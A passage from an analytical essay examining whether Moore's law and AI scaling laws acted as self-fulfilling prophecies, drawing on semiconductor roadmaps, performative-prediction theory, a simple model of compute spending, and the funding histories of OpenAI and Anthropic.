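Moore's law fits transistor counts better, although the two-year version was accurate only over the long run and was a poor guide to any particular five years. Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's microprocessors and found that the count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. It then rose sharply when Intel began to put fast memory on the same chip as the processor. Tuomi's figures run from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, a doubling every 24 or 25 months, though he concludes that the law "never was valid". A forecast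 made in 1971 using the two-year rule would have been about 25 percent too high after 29 years, while one using 18 months would have been too high by a factor of 35.

Memory chips improved at a more regular pace. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, transistor density on standard memory chips (dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM) doubled about every 26 months. DRAM chips are easy to design because they are large arrays of identical cells, so progress depended mainly on manufacturing.

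### Competition in memory chips

Before the late 1970s, American firms made most of the world's chips, using many incompatible designs. When the few firms able to make the next memory chip were late, the whole generation was late, and nobody lost much. This changed when Japanese firms entered the market. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi together in a research programme on chip manufacturing and paid 40 percent of the cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars.

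When firms competed to make the 64K chip, which stored about 64,000 bits, most American firms tried to get ahead by building in new techniques they would need for the next generation, and they ran into delays. The Japanese firms improved their existing design and reached the market almost two years earlier. Only Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up, by redesigning their chips at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese companies held three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

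A firm that brought a chip out late had to sell it at a lower price. Tuomi reports that one price index for memory chips fell by about 37 percent a year between 1980 and 1985. At that rate, a chip that comes out two years late sells for about 40 percent of the original price. Earlier firms have by then increased production and cut their costs, so they can still make money at a price where the latecomer loses it. An overambitious firm also suffers, as the American firms did, if its extra innovations delay the product. Both penalties pushed firms towards a common pace, and would have done so even if nobody had heard of Moore's law.

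The pressure to keep pace with Moore's law had limits. Even Intel, which Moore ran, stopped keeping pace in memory chips when doing so was no longer profitable. In the mid-1980s it had a leading design for a one-megabit memory chip, but it would have needed about $400 million of new facilities to become a significant producer. Nobody was making money in memory, and there was no obvious prospect that anyone would. Moore recalled that the decision not to invest was "very easy".

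### The roadmaps

No chip maker can keep the pace by itself. A new generation of chips needs machines that project finer patterns of light onto silicon, chemicals that react to that light, and instruments that detect smaller defects, and other companies make most of these. If a generation depends on ten suppliers and each has a 95 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is about 60 percent.

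Each supplier also has to guess when the others will be ready. Suppose they all expect the next generation in three years. A supplier that finishes in two has spent its money a year before anyone can use the product, so nobody hurries and the generation takes three years. If they all expect it in two years, a slow supplier risks losing its customers to a rival, so they all hurry. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling, provided engineers can meet the date. A shared date is useful because each firm then knows what the others expect.

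In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore understood Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. He and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. They also set up the technology roadmaps of the 1990s, which gave the industry a common direction and pace.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, organised the first national roadmap in 1992 and published further editions in 1994 and 1997. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, and the first full international edition followed in 1999. The experts who wrote the roadmaps listed the technologies that chip makers would need over about the next fifteen years and judged how ready the possible solutions were. They did not write research plans for individual firms or model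 the market.

To coordinate on a date, firms also had to agree on what the date referred to. The international roadmap divided the life of a chip into stages:

- In the year of demonstration, somebody shows that the chip is feasible.
- At introduction, usually two or three years later, the leading manufacturer ships small quantities of samples.
- Production begins when the leading manufacturer ships in volume and a second one follows within three months.
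- The lowest cost comes later, when manufacturers have refined the process and competition has done its work.

Engineers demonstrated the one-gigabit memory chip in 1997 and introduced it in 1999, and the roadmap forecast volume production in 2003. A machine supplier who aimed for the wrong date could be off by six years.

The roadmaps mattered to finance as well as engineering. Before approving a factory, a company normally compares its cost with the present value of its expected earnings, which counts later money as worth less. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a two-year delay removes 17 percent of that value even if prices hold steady. A finance department therefore cannot value the factory without estimating when other companies' machines will arrive. A mistaken date was expensive, since a new chip factory cost about $2 billion by 2002. In *Mediating instruments and making markets*,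 Miller and O'Leary (2007) treat Moore's law and the roadmaps as instruments that connect expectations about science to decisions about capital spending.

It is harder to show that the roadmaps changed the pace. In the 1970s a new generation of manufacturing technology usually came every three years. The interval later varied between one and five years, until chip makers made a concerted effort in the 1990s to bring it to two. This suggests that the industry partly chose its pace. But the personal computer market was also growing quickly then, which gave firms good reason to hurry even without a roadmap.

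The planners' own forecasts also departed from the slogan. Tuomi points out that in the 2001 roadmap they defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months and promised that the industry would stay on the trend, but assumed a doubling every three years in their near-term forecasts for microprocessors. A supplier who planned from those forecasts would have prepared for about a tenfold increase over a decade, rather than the hundredfold increase implied by the slogan.

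The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. By then only a few companies still made the most advanced chips, and they could agree on dates directly with their suppliers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) replaced the roadmap with one that covers whole computing systems as well as chips.

### What historians disagree about

Many accounts describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, including the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*, which also calls it one of the industry's driving principles. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, explains that because the trend was regular and predictable, it had "organizing and coordinating effects" on chip firms, whose roadmap took it as the baseline assumption. Moore came to agree, describing the law in the mid-1990s as more or less a self-fulfilling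 prophecy because everyone in the industry thought that any firm that left the curve would fall behind.

Lécuyer accepts that the law shaped the industry but gives Intel a much larger role in that process. In his account, Moore designed the law as a tool with several uses, including selling chips, beating other firms and driving innovation inside Fairchild and Intel. Intel then managed the roadmaps skilfully, which helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. The law could still have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a firm that gains from a fast pace has a reason to convince its suppliers that the pace will continue. The two accounts differ over whether the shared schedule was neutral. If Lécuyer is right, the schedule favoured the company best able to keep to it, and the industry's consensus was partly a result of Intel's strategy.

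His claim about Moore's intentions seems to conflict with Moore's recollection that nobody was planning around the law in 1975. Both could be true if Moore used the law inside his own companies well before the rest of the industry adopted it. Moore also enjoyed being modest about his prediction, so his account of what he meant by it may be unreliable.

Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry, partly because the industry did not follow it and partly because he sees other causes. In his view, inventions from outside the industry repeatedly revived weak demand for chips. Calculators and digital watches came first, followed by larger computers, the IBM personal computer in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. New software also used up whatever speed the chips provided, so customers bought faster ones.

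These causes are real, and firms still need customers who want their chips. But in Tuomi's own history, belief in the forecast plays a larger part than he concludes. In the early 1960s Noyce promised to sell Fairchild's chips for far less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall. The low prices brought in customers, and the industry generally adopted the practice. Tuomi describes chip makers as "continuously falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold and rescue them economically. He is describing firms that acted on a forecast and so helped it come true, even if the forecast was vague and the timing irregular.

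The early growth came before Moore's law had a following, so cost, competition and demand explain it better. From the 1980s firms increasingly treated the pace as given, and from the 1990s they had a formal schedule, so shared expectations plausibly contributed to the later regularity. How much they contributed remains a matter of judgement, because there is no chip industry without a Moore's law to compare with.

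### The growing cost of each doubling

Chip makers have needed more and more researchers to keep the doubling steady. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth in chip density with the number of researchers working to produce it. They found that doubling the density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

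The study defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity falls to one-eighteenth. In the semiconductor industry, productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the study. The industry therefore had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep up the pace. By the same definition, if it had kept its research staff at the level of the early 1970s, chip density would have been doubling every 36 years by the end of the period, instead of every two.

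The 36-year figure depends on measuring progress in percentages. The *Must-Read* on the study from Equitable Growth, an American economic research centre, objects to this choice. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. On this view, it is unsurprising that the later doubling takes a couple of dozen times as many researchers, and each researcher now adds far more transistors than before.

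The objection affects whether the researchers should be called less productive, but on either measure, companies and governments had to pay for many more of them to keep the line straight on a logarithmic graph. Bloom and colleagues conclude that growth stayed exponential because effort increased enough to offset the falling productivity. The smooth curve therefore makes it easy to overlook how steeply effort rose, much as a straight line on a graph of AI loss makes it easy to overlook a millionfold increase in compute.

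The study rules out the idea that the doubling was a property of silicon that would have continued whatever anyone spent. It does not establish why firms spent the money. They may have hired the researchers because they learned from the roadmap what pace to expect, or simply because better chips sold well.

### Dates and agreements in chips and in AI

Suppliers could get a deadline from Moore's law. If chip makers took three years to double the number of transistors on a chip, the two-year version of the law was wrong, and anyone who had invested based on it lost money. An AI scaling law has no date in it, so the makers of chips and power equipment have to learn when to be ready from developers' orders and announced plans.

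Scaling laws specify what to buy more exactly than Moore's law did. Moore's law set a target number of components per chip, but engineers still had to discover how to fit them. With the 2022 recipe, a developer who knows its budget can work out how large a model to train and how much text to use, and can estimate the resulting loss. One company with enough money can act on this without waiting for the rest of the industry.

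The chip roadmap was also a joint agreement. People from companies that competed to sell chips but needed the same machines and materials wrote it, and together they could write a slower pace into the plan, as they did with the three-year doubling of 2001. AI developers took the recipes of 2020 and 2022 from published papers, and no committee decided how large the next models should be. Each developer follows the recipe while watching its rivals, which resembles the race for the 64K memory chip more than the later roadmap. A developer that wants a slower pace has no common schedule to amend, and it risks the fate of the American memory makers if it slows down alone.

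## Which part of the AI trend can belief produce?

A developer deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals and suppliers expect, so expectations affect how much compute the industry buys. Expectations have much less effect on a finished model's loss. If two developers train models of the same design on the same text, the models end up with about the same loss even if only one developer believes in scaling laws. Belief can therefore speed up the compute trend, but it cannot by itself change how loss responds to compute.

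### Merton's bank and Halley's comet

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the 1940s. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he describes a flourishing bank in 1932. Depositors hear a rumour that the bank is insolvent and queue to take out their money. The queue frightens other depositors, and after two days of withdrawals the bank is insolvent. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in a new way, which makes it true. He calls the result a "reign of error", because whoever spread the rumour can point to the failed bank as proof that they were right all along.

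Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit, as Merton also pointed out. Developers' beliefs about the relation between compute and loss do not change that relation either. Suppose every developer believed the exponent was 0.10 instead of 0.05. They would expect ten times the compute to cut the loss by 21 percent, and they might spend much more as a result, but the loss would still fall by only 11 percent. Likewise, developers' belief in the 2020 recipe did not make very large models the best use of their compute.

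A forecast of the compute trend can fit Merton's definition. Suppose an analyst forecasts that training compute will grow fivefold next year, when developers plan only to double it. The forecast is false at first, but if investors and chip suppliers believe it, they may provide enough money and chips for developers to make it true. The actual trend is only partly self-fulfilling, because developers would have bought more compute anyway as chips became cheaper and AI products sold.

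Merton also suggested a way to tell whether people made a belief true or it was true already. White trade unionists of his time kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Merton argued that exclusion had left these workers little choice but to break strikes, and noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted them. A sceptic can similarly test a scaling law by training the same series of small models and measuring their losses. Testing the compute trend is much harder because it would require an industry that had dropped the belief.

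Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds a condition he finds implicit in Merton's examples. At least some of the people involved must fail to see that their own belief produced the outcome. AI developers know that compute grows because they buy it, so by this stricter standard, a developer who announces a large data centre and then builds it has only carried out a plan. The condition better fits an investor who sees the rising trend as an outside force and lends money because of it.

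The historian Cyrus Mody describes a similar misunderstanding among chip makers in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*. They all took the steps needed to keep Moore's law going but felt subject to it, because each firm believed that its partners and competitors had no choice either. An AI developer is in much the same position if it believes its rivals will keep buying compute whatever it does. It knows that it produces part of the trend but may still see the rest as a fact of nature.

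### Can a published forecast still come true?

Philosophers call a prediction reflexive if making it public affects whether it comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible. He reasoned that people react to a published forecast and so make it wrong. The forecaster can correct for their reaction, but they will then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

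In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that the corrections can come to an end. Write *g* for the published forecast and *R*(*g*) for the outcome after people have reacted to it. The forecast comes true if

$$R(g) = g$$

Suppose analysts forecast that compute will grow by a factor of *g* next year, and developers and suppliers react so that it actually grows by a factor of *R*(*g*) = 1.5 + 0.7*g*. If the analysts forecast a doubling, compute grows 2.9-fold. If they correct the forecast to 2.9, compute grows 3.5-fold. Each further correction is 70 percent as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 5, and a published forecast of 5 comes true.

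The general proof requires only that the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and never jumps as the forecast changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it by drawing a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Any unbroken line from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, including Henshel, think the assumption that people react this smoothly misrepresents social life so badly that the theorem rarely applies. This objection plausibly applies to AI investment, since a supplier either builds a new chip factory or does not. Suppose suppliers build one only if analysts forecast at least fourfold growth, and compute grows fivefold with the factory and twofold without it. Analysts would then be right whether they forecast twofold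 or fivefold growth, and the outcome would depend on which forecast suppliers believed.

A jump in the other direction can leave no correct forecast. If analysts predict a chip shortage, suppliers may build so much that chips become plentiful, but if they predict plenty, suppliers may hold back and cause a shortage. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds that unless forecasters use a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even for an otherwise well-behaved economy.

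In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) handles the jumps by letting the forecaster choose among predictions at random. He proves that a forecaster can then always learn, from a reasonable amount of data, to be right on average. But these predictions may be useless. In the chip example, the forecaster could pick at random between predictions just above and just below the level at which suppliers change their minds. The predictions would match the average outcome, but nobody could use them to tell which years will have shortages.

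The philosopher Roger Buck wrote about reflexive predictions in 1963. Grunberg and Modigliani complained in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood their theorem. Another of his points, explained in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, is that calling a prediction reflexive means comparing the conditions it disturbed with some idea of normal conditions. A forecaster who ignores the disturbance may think a successful prediction confirms a theory when people's reactions to the prediction made it come true.

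For the compute trend, normal conditions would mean the compute that developers would have bought without any forecasts, and nobody knows how much that is. A single training run avoids this problem. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss may have helped the company decide to pay for the run, but the loss depended on the model and the text, so the close match between forecast and result was not the kind of spurious confirmation Buck had in mind.

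### What use does to a model

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how economic theories affect markets, distinguished several grades of performativity in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises three of them. Performativity is generic if people use a model, effective if using it changes what they do, and "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if using it makes the world more like the model. Biggs regards Barnesian performativity as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy.

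MacKenzie's main example is the Black–Scholes formula for the price of an option, which is a right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Traders in Chicago used the formula to value options, and actual prices moved closer to it. He also described counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the world less like it. In the 1980s, many American funds protected themselves with a strategy derived from option theory, selling more shares as prices fell. The theory assumed that these sales were too small to affect the market, but so many funds adopted the strategy that their selling may have deepened the crash of October 1987.

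Scaling laws easily meet the first two conditions. Developers use them, and the laws have changed the size of the models they build. But buying more compute does not make a scaling law more accurate, because the law doesn't predict how fast compute will grow. The purchase only moves the developer further along the curve. Barnesian performativity fits a forecast such as "compute will grow fivefold a year", which becomes more accurate if enough people act on it.

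Widespread use of the recipe could also undermine it. A developer planning one large run can treat the price of chips and the supply of good text as fixed. But if every developer follows the recipe, their orders push up the price of chips, so the same budget buys less compute, which would slow the compute trend. Developers may also run short of new text and train on the same passages repeatedly, which could raise the loss above the curve and make the law a worse guide.

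The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term "performativity" for utterances such as "I promise", where saying the words is itself the act of promising. In *Performativity*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki argues that MacKenzie's broader use of the term blurs the difference between constituting something and causing it. The objection matters for AI because declaring a belief in scaling does not itself create compute. A developer has to find money, chips and electricity, and belief can fail to secure any one of them.

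### Stable predictions and refitting

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought these questions into machine learning. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher interest makes default more likely, so the bank's decisions alter the data it will later use to refit its model. The paper calls a model stable if refitting it on the data it helped produce leaves it unchanged.

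Their coin example shows how this works. Suppose that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, but every percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds another 0.2 of a point. A forecast of 70 percent raises the actual rate to 74. The forecaster refits and predicts 74, which raises the rate to 74.8. Further refits lead to 75 percent, where forecast and outcome agree. In general, if the coin starts with a bias of *μ* and a fraction *ε* of the forecast bias feeds back into the outcome, the stable bias is

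$$\theta = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Here *μ* is 20 points, *ε* is 0.2 and the stable bias is 25 points.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the forecaster's measure of error meets certain conditions. With stronger feedback, refitting may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so refitting alternates forever between 0 and 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the stability guarantee to many more situations by using learning methods that keep adjusting as new data arrive.

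Exaggerating may also reduce a forecaster's error. In the coin example, predicting 83.3 percent gives the lowest average squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7 percent of the time. The forecast is less accurate about the coin's bias, but it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A chip supplier might steer the compute trend by publishing bold forecasts, but it could not lower a model's loss that way, because *ε* is zero for a given training run.

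Belief can still determine which training runs people try. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no reason to change course, even if a better course exists. The 2020 recipe was somewhat similar. Developers used it to build very large models, and could not learn from those models how much better a smaller one would have done. Belief in the recipe caused this gap in the evidence, though it did not change any model's loss.

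### The same law on two trends

Suppose two developers start with the same model, which has a loss of 6, and both follow the scaling law with an exponent of 0.05. The first increases its compute fivefold a year and the second 1.5-fold. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, each year's loss is *g*^(−0.05) times the last:

$$5^{-0.05} = 0.923 \qquad 1.5^{-0.05} = 0.980$$

The first developer's loss falls by about 7.7 percent a year and the second's by about 2 percent.

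| Year | Compute, growing 5× a year | Loss | Compute, growing 1.5× a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 2.7 | 58 | 4.9 |

The first developer halves its loss in less than nine years, while the second would need about 34. Although their losses fall at different rates over time, their results lie on a single line when plotted against compute. If the formula includes a floor, the annual percentage declines are smaller once the loss is close to it, but the first developer's loss still falls faster. With the Chinchilla exponent, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about 25 percent a year for the first developer and 7 percent for the second.

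A developer that spent the same amount every year would roughly match the slower trend, since that is about how fast chips have lately improved for their price. To achieve fivefold growth, the developer must also more than triple its spending each year. Belief mainly affects this spending. It may also affect the slower trend somewhat, because chip makers invest in better chips partly because they expect AI developers to buy them.

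### A model of the loop

Belief leads to spending, and the results of the spending then change what people believe. The loop has five steps:

1. The developer uses the scaling law to work out how far more compute would lower the loss, and estimates what the better model would earn.
2. It invests a share of the expected earnings.
3. The money buys compute at the current prices of chips and electricity.
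4. The developer trains the model and gets roughly the loss that the law predicts.
5. Customers decide what the model is worth to them, and the developer revises its estimate of future earnings.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a similar loop from finance to infrastructure, capability and productivity. Herrera stresses that capable systems do not guarantee productivity, and that poor productivity can undermine the expectations behind further investment. The framework is conceptual, but a simple equation can show when such a loop settles, grows or collapses.

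Let *S* be a year's spending and *q* the compute that a dollar buys. The year's compute is then *qS*, and the loss is proportional to (*qS*)^(−0.05). Suppose that earnings vary as the loss to the power −*n*, so for small changes a 1 percent lower loss raises earnings by about *n* percent. If the developer expects this year's earnings to continue and invests a fixed share of them, next year's spending is

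$$S_{t+1} = B\,(q_t S_t)^m, \qquad m = 0.05\,n$$

where *B* is a constant that includes the share invested. The important quantity is *m*, the percentage by which spending rises next year if compute is 1 percent higher this year. Lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 22 percent more compute. If the improvement also raises earnings by more than 22 percent, *m* is above 1. If it raises them by less, *m* is below 1.

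To see what follows, hold *q* constant and choose units in which spending of 100 produces just enough earnings to pay for another 100:

| Extra earnings from a 1% lower loss | *m* | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.5 | 200 | 141 | 119 | 109 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 120 | 131 | 151 | 185 |
| 35% | 1.5 | 80 | 72 | 61 | 47 |

When *m* is below 1, the loop settles, and a developer's initial belief affects spending in the first few years but not where it ends up. An optimist who begins by spending 200 earns less than expected and cuts back towards 100. A pessimist who begins at 50 earns more than expected and raises spending towards the same level.

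When *m* is above 1, a small difference in initial belief can decide the outcome. The developer that starts at 120 earns enough to justify spending more, while the one that starts at 80 has to spend less and less. Both have the same scaling law, chips and customers, and each finds its original outlook confirmed. The compute trend is then self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, or close to it. Growth cannot continue forever, because a shortage of chips, electricity or customers would eventually lower *q* or *m*.

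Chips also improve, so *q* rises. If it rises 1.5-fold a year and *m* is below 1, compute eventually grows each year by a factor of

$$1.5^{\,1/(1-m)}$$

The multiplier 1/(1 − *m*) has the same form as the one in the coin example. If *m* is zero, spending stays constant and compute grows 1.5-fold a year. If *m* is 0.75, compute grows about fivefold and spending about 3.4-fold. These rates are close to the actual ones only because 0.75 was chosen to reproduce them, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. The calculation does show that moderate feedback could increase the annual fall in loss from 2 percent to nearly 8 percent without any change in the scaling law.

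The model omits outside investors, who can pay for compute years before it earns anything. Their optimism can keep spending above the level that earnings would support until they lose patience. The model also assumes that the developer knows the exponent and cannot change it, although engineers do a good deal of work to keep training runs close to the forecast.

### Engineers and the curve

If a large run heads for a loss of 2.00 when the forecast was 1.96, engineers look for a fault, such as a software bug or a learning rate that is too high. They fix the problem and restart the run from an earlier point. A run that matches the forecast attracts less suspicion, even though it may also have a bug that kept it from reaching 1.94. This uneven checking brings the results closer to the curve than they would be without a forecast.

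Developers also design their training methods to be predictable. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that it had built systems meant to behave consistently from small runs to large ones. This let it use the small runs as a guide and made the large run more likely to follow the law fitted to them. This is a mild form of Barnesian performativity, since people who rely on a regularity try to preserve the conditions in which it holds.

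Engineers can repair a fault that raises the loss, but they cannot bring the loss below what the model and the text allow. They also do not always succeed in making results match a formula, as the plain Chinchilla formula's large misses on the Delphi suite showed.

Developers can also affect the curve through their choice of data. Cleaner or more relevant training text can lower the loss on a fixed test, which reflects a real improvement in the model. Switching to a test text that is easier to predict lowers the measured loss even if the model is no better. A curve that combines results on different texts could therefore look smooth partly because of how people chose the texts. Comparing every model on the same unseen text avoids this problem.

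Belief can affect the loss only indirectly. People who believe in the curve work harder on the program and the text, and over several years this work can change the constants in the law and perhaps the exponent.

### The need for efficiency

Engineers also have to make each step affordable. In Lu's 2025 model, cutting the loss by about a third, at an exponent of 0.048, takes some 3,000 times the original compute. If efficiency stopped improving, a developer who bought the same amount of compute every year would need about 3,000 years to do this.

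Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates two quantities that people often run together. "Logical compute" is the amount of calculation that a standard version of the model would require, and he argues that this is what the *C* in a scaling law should mean. The physical burden is the energy, and more broadly the time and equipment, needed to carry it out:

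$$\text{energy} = \frac{\text{logical compute}}{\text{efficiency}}$$

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule takes about 560 megawatt-hours of electricity. If efficiency doubles, it takes about 280, and the predicted loss stays the same. Developers can get these gains from better chips, less precise arithmetic, models that use only some of their parameters for each token, or software that keeps the chips busy. In Lu's words, successful engineers make it "cheaper to remain on" the curve.

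This definition partly guarantees that the law continues to hold. Suppose an engineer finds a method that reaches the same loss with half the operations. Someone who counts the operations actually performed would say the curve had shifted, while Lu would say efficiency had doubled and the curve had not moved. Both descriptions fit the facts. Lu keeps the standard version of the model as a fixed reference because otherwise it is hard to distinguish a gain in efficiency from a change in how compute is counted. But anyone who claims that engineering leaves the scaling law unchanged should say which kind of compute they mean.

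Lu acknowledges that AI has no agreed pace for such gains. He cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency on an image-recognition task doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or 0.75 doublings a year. He also cites a more than 280-fold fall in the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between late 2022 and late 2024, or about 4.1 halvings a year. He notes that the figures are not directly comparable, because one measures the computation needed for training and the other the price customers pay.

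His claim that repeated doublings are required is too strong over a few years, because developers can spend more instead of improving efficiency, as they mostly have so far. Over a longer period, the requirement is hard to avoid. If the cost of the largest training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, and that run costs $1 billion today, the largest run in five years will cost about $525 billion. Investors who believe in scaling can pay engineers to look for savings before costs reach that level, but the size of the savings depends on the physics of chips and on how much computation current methods waste.

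## Did scaling laws cause the spending?

AI developers have raised their compute mainly by spending more money on it. Scaling laws gave them an argument for spending more, but a company may find an argument for investors after it has decided to spend. The claim that the laws caused the spending implies that companies would have spent less without them. Dates provide a first check on this claim, because a paper from January 2020 cannot have caused a decision in 2017.

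The looser belief that bigger computers lead to better AI is older than the 2020 paper and doesn't depend on a fitted curve. That belief alone could have led to some of the spending.

### OpenAI's plans before 2020

During its legal dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2024) published emails from its early years. In these emails, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led its research, came to see compute as more important. In February 2016 he wrote that researchers could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less. By June 2017 he was telling Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly.

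Between those dates, engineers had learned to make hundreds of chips work together on one experiment. Previously, a large cluster let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but not much larger ones. Now a laboratory could run an experiment a hundred times bigger than a single machine allowed, in about the same time. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and Sutskever reported that the program performed better as OpenAI added machines. He asked for ten times as many GPUs (graphics processors, the chips most used for training AI) within a month or two.

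On 12 July 2017 he sent a longer plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in equipment and $5–6 million in running costs over the following year. "Each year, we'll need to exponentially increase our hardware spend," he wrote, adding that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

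Sutskever had no fitted curve to support this. He argued from history that neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models, had been the right idea and had only needed faster computers. Breakthroughs had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so a laboratory's hardware limited what it could discover in that time. He also expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which may be why his estimate for AGI was so low. The same email predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. A funder in 2017 therefore had to trust Sutskever's judgement, because the graph available to funders in 2020 did not yet exist.

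OpenAI has an interest in showing that it needed capital early, because it uses that need to defend having become a profit-making company. But Sutskever wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, so he cannot have tailored them to it.

OpenAI also acted on the plan before it had the scaling law. In December 2018 Musk told its leaders to raise billions of dollars a year immediately or give up, and in March 2019 they set up a company that could offer investors a limited profit. *AI and Compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018, had already reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling roughly every three and a half months since 2012, which is about elevenfold growth a year. Both OpenAI's demand for compute and the compute trend therefore came before OpenAI published a scaling law for language models.

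### The pitch to investors

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 paper, left OpenAI with other staff to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained documents Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to AIwire (2023), which relayed the report. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports a longer-term aim of raising up to $5 billion over two years. Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best AI of the day and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months.

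According to the documents, training would take around 10²⁵ FLOP. Investors thus had a price, an amount of compute and the promise of a model "ten times more capable". But no scaling law predicts such a result. At that scale, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 2 or 3 percent, and Anthropic had to persuade investors that this would make the model far more useful.

Anthropic also told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Investors could believe this claim about competition without having seen a scaling law. The pitch therefore shows that Anthropic expected investors to pay for scale, but not which of its arguments convinced them.

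By 2026 Anthropic could point to customers instead of the scaling law. Fortune (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion. In announcing the May round, Anthropic cited growing demand and promised to expand its compute "at the pace our customers need". It had signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. The law was probably more persuasive in 2023, when the company had much less revenue.

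Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the trend into an investment strategy. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that extrapolated growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency to argue that AGI was plausible by 2027. He founded an investment firm with the same name that year. The blogger kiankyars (2026) wrote that its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund invested more in the shares of electricity and computing suppliers than in those of AI model developers.

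The fund's disclosed positions grew from about $225 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog warns that this growth includes new investors' money and possibly borrowing as well as profit. In the first quarter of 2026 the total reached $13.68 billion, but *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) shows that $8.46 billion of it was in put options on chip companies, which gain value when share prices fall. That $8.46 billion is the value of the underlying shares, which is usually much more than the options cost. Without the puts, the disclosed positions were worth about $5.2 billion, slightly less than in the previous quarter. Aschenbrenner may have been hedging, or he may have thought that compute would keep growing but chip shares were too expensive.

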